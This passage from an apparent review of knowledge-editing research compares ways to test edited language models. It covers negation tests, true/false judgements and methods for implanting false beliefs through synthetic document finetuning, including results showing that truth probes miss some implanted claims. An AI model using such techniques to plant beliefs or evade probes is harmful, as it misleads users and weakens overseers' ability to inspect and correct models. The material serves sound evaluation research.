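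On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J ranked last when judged by top-ranked tokens (35.3%) and first when judged by generated text (54.3%). This is partly because RippleEdits includes questions about facts the edit should not change, which by design the unedited model answers correctly when it generates text freely.

Scoring generated text introduces other errors. Pohl and colleagues used a program that counted an answer as correct if the expected words appeared anywhere in it. When asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, a model wrote about the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The program marked this correct because the expected answer was "Rome". People checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common as the texts grew beyond about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, the program's scores matched the human ratings in 88–92%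 of cases, depending on the dataset, and those of the better of two language models used as judges matched in 90–96%.

### Side effects in longer texts

Short answers give an edited model little opportunity to contradict itself. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) describes LEME, an early attempt to test longer answers. In LEME, a model writes two passages, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely related. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the related passage might be about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. The passages are rated from 1 to 7 on whether they reflect the edit, keep other facts right, avoid contradictions, stay on topic and read naturally.

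This format revealed errors that a test of the next few words would miss. After an edit that gave the writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the model described a different person, a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod, then attributed it to Apple in the next sentence. After an edit that moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the model described her teacher as Polish too. Hard negatives are meant to detect errors like this last one.

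Rosati and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT in particular disturbed other facts. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average rating for how accurately the model kept to the facts about the edited subject fell from 3.5 without an edit to 1.9 with ROME and 2.0 with MEMIT. Finetuning did about as badly, at 2.1, while putting the new fact in the prompt barely changed the rating.

The ratings for factual consistency and for avoiding contradictions barely correlated with standard short tests (between −0.08 and 0.05). The team took this to mean that LEME measures something the short tests miss. But noisy ratings also weaken correlations, and the people who rated a small sample agreed poorly. Most of the ratings came from a model trained largely on GPT-4's judgements. LEME is therefore better evidence that such errors occur than of how common they are.

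### Where answer perplexity works

Generating and grading answers takes a lot of resources, and likelihood can be a good substitute for some purposes. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (August 2026) compared likelihood with generated answers on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which sources give more than one answer. For example, Frederick Douglass's birth year appears as both 1817 and 1818. The models had to answer from memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded whether they gave all the documented answers, only some, or none correctly. Its grades agreed with human annotators' in 90–93% of cases.

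Pan and colleagues placed the documented answers in a short reply and measured the perplexity of the answer tokens alone. In all four models they examined, perplexity tended to be lowest on questions where the model's own reply was complete, higher where it was partial and highest where it failed. They suggest using perplexity as a substitute for grading generated answers because it takes fewer resources.

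This doesn't conflict with the problems of likelihood in editing, because it compares questions within one model. Type loss is about the same for similar questions in the same model, so differences in total loss mostly reflect knowledge. An edit, however, can change the type loss on all of them at once. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 nat on a question it answers correctly and 4 nats on one it gets wrong. If an edit lowers both losses by 0.4 nats by making answers of this form more likely, perplexity will still separate the two questions, but the lower average loss doesn't mean that the edit added knowledge about either.

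A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still ranks a group of people correctly by weight. But if someone corrects it between two weighings, it will show a weight loss that never happened.

Pan and colleagues did not edit any models, so their results support using perplexity to find which facts a given model recalls well, but not to measure an edit's effects. To test the second use, researchers would have to calculate how much perplexity changes on each question after an edit and check whether that predicts the change in the model's written answer.

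## Held-out tests of whether the model has learned the fact

A written answer shows what an edited model produces for one question, but not whether it would give the same answer to questions where that answer is wrong. If an edited model writes "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, it may have learned a new location for the tower, or it may write "Rome" whenever the tower comes up. To tell these apart, researchers need prompts that the edit did not cover. The most useful are prompts that a model can't answer correctly just by making the edit target more likely.

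### Why many models fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues, the team that ran EVOKE on newer models, explain the problem in terms of identifiability. Data identify a model if no other model fits them equally well. A language model consists of a next-token distribution for every possible prefix, which is the text that comes before the next token. If p is the distribution of the edit texts and P is the edited model, the divergence between them is a sum over prefixes:

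KL(p‖P) = Σ p(prefix) × KL(p(next token | prefix) ‖ P(next token | prefix))

Suppose the edit is the single sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Only prefixes of that sentence have a probability above zero under p, so the formula multiplies the model's predictions after all other prefixes by zero. Two models that differ only in those predictions therefore have the same loss on the edit. The table shows three such models.

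| Model | The Eiffel Tower is in | The Eiffel Tower is not in | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Rome | Which river flows past the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the new location | Rome | Another city | True | The Tiber |
| Links the tower to one word | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Has memorised one sentence | Rome | As before | False | The Seine |

All three could reach a loss of zero on the edit. Which one an edit produces depends on what Ye and colleagues call inductive biases, including the model's original weights, the layers the method changes, and settings such as the learning rate. In their experiments, such settings changed how much MEMIT overfitted, even though the edits fitted equally well.

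They describe three ways to influence the outcome. Researchers can add the harder questions to the training data, build assumptions about how models store facts into the editing method, as MEMIT does, or train a separate network to produce good updates, as MEND does. Adding the harder questions to the training data removes the ambiguity for them, but those questions can then no longer serve as a held-out test.

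A low loss on the edit can't guarantee good behaviour on other prompts, so generalisation has to be tested. This limit applies to all training on a limited amount of text, and it doesn't imply that edits generalise badly. Pretraining also leaves out most possible prompts, and models still answer many of them well. A loss on hard negatives has the same limit, because models that give "Kyoto" a higher probability at the end of one passage can still differ widely in what they predict about Kyoto in other passages.

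### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used negation to look for the second kind of model in the table. (This is a different paper from the one that compared KL divergence with fixed answers.) In one example, they made one edit from a false statement about a French actress, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", and another from its negation, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". They tested each edited model on both openings, "is" and "is not", and counted how often it continued with "English".

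They did this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Llama produced exactly the edit target. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest score among the nine methods.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
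|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 96.0–97.8 | 75.6–86.4 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |

A high figure is a success if the test agrees with the edit and an error if it disagrees. Most papers report only the first column of results, where all nine methods do well on CounterFact and zsRE.

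The last column contains the most serious errors. If a model has already learned that Danielle Darrieux spoke French, an edit saying that her mother language is not English should change nothing. Yet after such edits on CounterFact, Llama gave the denied answer as the true one in at least three quarters of cases, and Qwen did so in 63–82%. These errors can't be explained by a clumsy test failing to bring out what the models learned, because the edits never taught the answers they gave.

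Errors after "is not" are harder to interpret. In ordinary prose, a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is not" often continues with a wrong answer that a reader might expect. Some unedited models may also name the right answer after "is not", but the tables don't include any for comparison.

To combine the four figures, Liu and colleagues subtract the errors from the successes and call the result rectified efficacy. Its average can be written as

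rectified efficacy = (success on "is" + success on "is not" − both error rates) / 2

A perfect method would score 100. A general rise in the target's likelihood doesn't improve the score, because equal increases in all four figures cancel. On Llama, MEMIT scored 22.6 on CounterFact, 9.9 on zsRE, 26.7 on MQuAKE and 50.7 on Wiki-CounterFact.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but that is too strong for Wiki-CounterFact, where Llama wrote the target after "is not" in at most 8.2% of cases and Qwen in at most 14.8%. This result also depends on the score. When they checked only whether the target was more probable than the old answer, the rate after "is not" for Llama edited with MEMIT rose from 6.2% to 80.3%. The edited model rarely wrote the target after "is not", but it usually ranked the target above the old answer, even though the old answer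 would have been correct there.

They suspect that the edit links the subject's last token directly to the target, and that the words between them play little part. The methods' design makes this likely. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of "Darrieux" can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. MEMIT therefore edits the same key in both cases. Only its search for the new value uses the rest of the sentence.

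### Judging a statement instead of completing it

A model that has learned a fact should also recognise a statement of it as true. Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its edit target and asked the edited models to reply with one word, "True" or "False". Neither word is the edit target, so a link between "Darrieux" and "English" doesn't help much. These are the results for MEMIT, in percent:

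| Dataset | Llama completes with the target | Llama judges the statement true | Qwen completes with the target | Qwen judges the statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |

Across all methods, datasets and models, the judgement score was lower in 67 of these 72 pairs of figures. The best judgement score on CounterFact was 76.5%, for AlphaEdit on Llama.

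Liu and colleagues used the unedited model's answers as a form of control. They left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since those answers can't be attributed to the edit. They also left out statements that the original model called neither true nor false.

One weakness of this test is that "True" is always the right answer, so an edit that made a model agree with everything would get full marks. That may be why one method, EMMET, scored 74.1% with Qwen on MQuAKE even though the model completed only 38.2% of the same facts correctly. Pairing each statement with a similar false one would reveal this bias.

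### Training on claims that a text calls false

A model can learn to accept a claim even when its training texts explicitly call the claim false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a chosen claim for granted, and researchers finetune another model on them. One of their invented claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

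Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document. One version described the text as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. Another also identified the false parts, and a third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked, the models easily recognised from the warnings that the documents were untrustworthy. But finetuning on the documents still made the models treat the claims as true, and the warnings had little or no effect except on the most absurd claims.

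Instructing the model to pretend worked much better. In this version, the training texts were conversations, each preceded by a statement that the following facts were false and an instruction to act as if they were true. Without this preface, the finetuned model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers, but they didn't test this directly.

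The identifiability argument helps explain why a warning alone is not enough. To predict the documents, the model must make "450°F" more likely after a warning. The training data doesn't show what it should predict about cakes when there is no warning, so a model that gives the false temperature only after a warning has the same loss on the documents as a model that always gives it.

Labels can have an effect when the data give a reason to distrust one of them. In an experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, each of which agreed with one of the two. When most of these agreed with TechNews, the finetuned models followed TechNews on the remaining chatbots. The documents used by Slocum and colleagues contained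 no such evidence, and the results barely changed when the researchers rewrote them to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none.

### How deeply a model accepts a claim

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how similarly a model treats an implanted claim and facts learned in ordinary pretraining. They measure whether the model uses the claim in other contexts, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim looks like that of a true statement.

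They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, normally one at a time, in three ways. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim and used the most convincing one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They published the main comparison as charts, and the table describes the pattern for all but the most absurd claims.

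| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks and estimates that depend on the claim | Mostly uses the claim | Mostly fails to use it | Mostly uses the claim |
| Instruction to doubt what it was taught | Often drops the claim | Fails | Mostly keeps the claim |
| Four-turn debate with another model | Often drops the claim | Fails | Mostly keeps the claim |
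| Probe trained to pick out implanted falsehoods | Detects most claims | Detects most claims | Misses the most plausible claims |

The practical tasks require the model to use the claim without being asked for it. For the cake example, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A higher probability for "450°F" after one sentence about cakes would not be enough for estimating the budget.

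A probe is a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues first trained one on general knowledge, and claims from both prompting and synthetic documents mostly scored like true statements. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes still missed all the implanted claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about recent events before that cutoff. Even when a probe does identify a false claim, that doesn't prove the model rejects it, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

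AlphaEdit's poor results are partly due to the task. The method changes single associations between a subject and an answer, while each claim in this study came with several paragraphs of background. Slocum and colleagues had to break these paragraphs into separate one-sentence edits, which lost much of the connection between them. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. The results are therefore stronger evidence about AlphaEdit's ability to implant a detailed story than about its ability to teach a single fact, such as a country's capital.

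The amount and variety of training text also differ greatly. With synthetic documents, models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but did much worse on tasks that required using the claim. Testing with direct questions alone, even reworded ones, would not have revealed this difference.

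### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Synthetic documents worked less well for claims that conflict with basic science or history. A model finetuned on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, rather than an inverse square law, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that made this claim, it could identify the law as false. Such claims also took more documents to implant, and the probes detected them more easily.

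Before finetuning, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. On most of their tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in how well finetuning implanted the claims. The original model's rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

These tests also need the unedited model as a control. For events after the end of its training data, the original model often gave the "implanted" false answer before any finetuning. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, so the false version, in which the event never happened, seemed more plausible. Without the unedited model's results, a researcher would have attributed these answers to the finetuning.

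### Side effects of a deep edit

Synthetic document finetuning can cause a similar shift towards the training texts. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the documents brought up the implanted topic where it didn't belong. For example, after training on false trial results for a drug called Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy.

They then told each model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was. In another version, they said the information was true. The models mentioned the implanted topic about equally often in both, so it had become more prominent in their answers regardless of how the question described it. Mixing in web text and starting each document with a fixed marker, which the model did not have to predict, greatly reduced these mentions but had little effect on how well the models accepted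 the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a different side effect. Models finetuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones. The test asked whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, including invented names, was real, and compared the average probability of the answer "real" between the two groups. The finetuned models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, did not change beyond the noise.

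Sutradhar and Roger's method preserved more of this ability. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt before each document, so that the model would learn to accept any new fact placed there. They counted an answer only if it followed the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that met both conditions rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. But when challenged, the model abandoned the fact more often than one finetuned on documents about that specific fact.

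### When the old answer comes back

An edit can also leave the old fact alongside the new one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but it reverted to "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" preceded the same words.

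They call this superficial editing and tested for it by placing three kinds of text before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contains it. The table shows how often Llama returned to the old answer, in percent. Without the added text, all four methods succeeded on every edit.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
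| Finetuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had shown the problem, so these figures don't apply to edits in general and are more useful for finding the problem's cause than for estimating how common it is. A misleading prefix can also make an unedited model get well-established facts wrong, as GPT-J's lower score on CounterFact+ showed. A fairer comparison would put a wrong answer before facts the model learned in pretraining and count how often it repeats the wrong answer.

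To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without the added text, then copied one token's internal state from the first run into the second. Copying the state of the subject's last token made a difference mainly in the early layers, where the added text had weakened the new answer. Copying the state of the final token made a difference in the later layers, where the old answer overtook the new one. They traced this to particular attention heads that carry information about the old answer. MEMIT changes only MLP weights, so the edit leaves those heads' weights unchanged.

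### Consequences, and answers in conversation

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, the nearest river would be the Tiber. Researchers call such consequences of an edit ripple effects, after the 2023 RippleEdits benchmark. Multi-hop questions require a second fact in addition to the edit. Ye and colleagues report that edited models did poorly in the early studies of both, and that later attempts to improve locate-then-edit methods have not solved the problem.

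It isn't always clear what should follow from an edited fact. Slocum and colleagues ask whether a year on Earth would change in length if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether something else would keep it the same. They avoid the problem by describing a whole invented world in which the claim is true. Benchmarks with one-sentence edits have to rely on consequences that hold whatever else is true.

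Ye and colleagues argue that the usual tests also keep recent models from using abilities they have. In many benchmarks, the model must immediately complete a long phrase, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is". It has to give the final answer without first working out who the father is, whereas in a conversation it can write down that intermediate step.

To test this, they edited four chat models with four older methods, one false fact at a time, and asked EVOKE's multi-hop questions as an ordinary user would, without instructing the models to reason. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 5 for the quality of its reasoning from the new fact. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

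| | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Finetuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The unedited models scored close to zero, so the edits must have produced these answers. With ROME and Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the answers received full marks and 24.2% received none, so the model tended to use the new fact either fully or not at all. Among its correct answers, 81.3% went through the steps in order, similar to the 75% before editing. Human ratings of 100 answers largely agreed with the automatic ratings, with a correlation of 0.88.

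One edit changed the country of Wanne-Eickel Central, a railway station, from Germany to Switzerland. When asked about the official languages of the station's country, the MEMIT-edited Qwen3.5-9B placed the station in Switzerland and listed German, French, Italian and Romansh. It also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit.

These results are strong evidence that an edit can teach a model something even when the model fails to complete a phrase. They also indicate that MEMIT and ROME can produce usable knowledge, though Slocum and colleagues' experiments with AlphaEdit might suggest otherwise. Ye and colleagues attribute the success to the models' growing ability to combine facts, and MEMIT's scores rise from the weakest model to the strongest. But four models from different families are a small sample, and finetuning scored higher on the weakest model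 than on Llama or Mistral.

EVOKE's completion test also doesn't give a success rate that can be compared with the ratings of the chat answers. After MEMIT edits, the edit target was more probable than the right answer on 29–45% of multi-hop questions. On the rest, the right answer was more probable than the target, but the model might have completed the phrase with something else.

Correct answers to multi-hop questions also can't rule out a direct link between the subject and the edit target. For example, one edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin to Philadelphia, and the multi-hop question is which famous food is associated with his city. A model that produces "Philadelphia" whenever his name comes up can still answer "cheesesteaks". The same MEMIT edits overfitted badly on questions about other facts about the same subject, so a model can reason well from a new fact and still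 overfit to it.

### What counts as knowing

The studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Liu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to handle its negation and to recognise the fact as true. Ye and colleagues expect the model to use the fact correctly in conversation. Slocum and colleagues also expect it to defend the fact and to represent it internally as it does other truths.

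The strictest standard doesn't suit every purpose. A user who wants an up-to-date chatbot needs it to apply the new fact in ordinary conversation. Someone who implants false facts to test how a model behaves needs it to keep to them even when there is reason to doubt them. Resistance to challenge is desirable only if the fact is true, since a model that always keeps asserting a false claim when challenged is hard to correct.

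The form of the test also matters. Liu and colleagues' fact-checking prompt allowed only a one-word reply and forbade explanations, and Ye and colleagues think such restrictions hide what a model has learned. The drop from 98% to 65% for MEMIT on CounterFact may therefore overstate the problem. No one appears to have repeated the test with models that could reason first. The restriction can't excuse the errors after edits with "is not", however, because in those cases the model output a claim that had no basis.

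A more modest standard is enough for judging whether an edit changed what a model knows. The fact should affect the model's answers only where it is relevant, and this difference should be absent before the edit. A general rise in the target's likelihood doesn't meet this standard because it affects relevant and irrelevant prompts alike. A model can meet the standard for some uses of a fact and fail it for others, so it makes more sense to report which uses succeed than to give a single verdict.

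### How to build a held-out set

A held-out set for this standard needs prompts where the target is right, prompts where it is wrong, and prompts where the right answer uses other words. The table gives examples for an edit that teaches a model the capital of Mauritius.

| Purpose | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Which city is the capital of Mauritius? | Port Louis |
| Answer other than the target | True or false: the capital of Mauritius is Port Louis | True |
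| Check for a habit of agreeing | True or false: the capital of Mauritius is Curepipe | False |
| Consequence | On which coast of the island is the capital of Mauritius? | The northwest coast |
| Target wrong after negation | The capital of Mauritius is not | Any other place |
| Target wrong for a related place | The main town on the Mauritian island of Rodrigues is | Port Mathurin |
| Target wrong for another subject | The capital of Madagascar is | Antananarivo |

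The unedited model has to answer all the held-out questions too, because it may already know that Port Louis is the capital of Mauritius, or agree with any statement about Mauritius. Its answers can also show which consequences of the fact are fair to test. If it doesn't know which coast Port Louis is on, the edited model's failure on that question isn't evidence about the edit. If the unedited model still can't answer a question with the new fact in its prompt, the question is too hard to measure what a model learned from an edit.

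Researchers should choose the questions using only the unedited model. Keeping the questions that edited models get wrong, as Xie and colleagues did for their purpose, would exaggerate how often edits fail, and keeping those the models get right would understate it.

To separate learning from a general rise in the target's likelihood, they can subtract one change from another:

net gain = rise where the target is right − rise where the target is wrong

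The result of this subtraction depends on the scale. Suppose an edit adds 0.69 to the target's raw score after every prompt, which doubles its odds, p/(1 − p). A target at 30% would rise to 46%, and one at 5% would rise to 9.5%. The net gain would be about 12 percentage points, even though the edit raised the score equally after every prompt. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), both targets would rise by 0.69 and the net gain would be zero. For written answers, which provide only a success rate, it helps to compare prompts on which the unedited model gives the target about equally often.

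Each question should be tested both as a phrase to complete and in a conversation where the model may reason. If an edit succeeds only in conversation, the model has access to the fact but needs intermediate steps to reach it. If it succeeds only on completions, the model has probably learned little beyond the wording. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

A held-out set also loses its value if researchers train on it or use it to choose settings. For example, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward answers that accepted a fact without mentioning the prompt, the same behavior they used to measure acceptance. Scores rose, in some tests almost to the level reached by finetuning on documents about the specific fact. Although they tested on different kinds of questions from those used in training, they warn that the higher scores may not reflect deeper acceptance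 of the facts. Researchers who tune an editing method on one set of prompts therefore need a second set, with other facts and other kinds of questions, for the final test.
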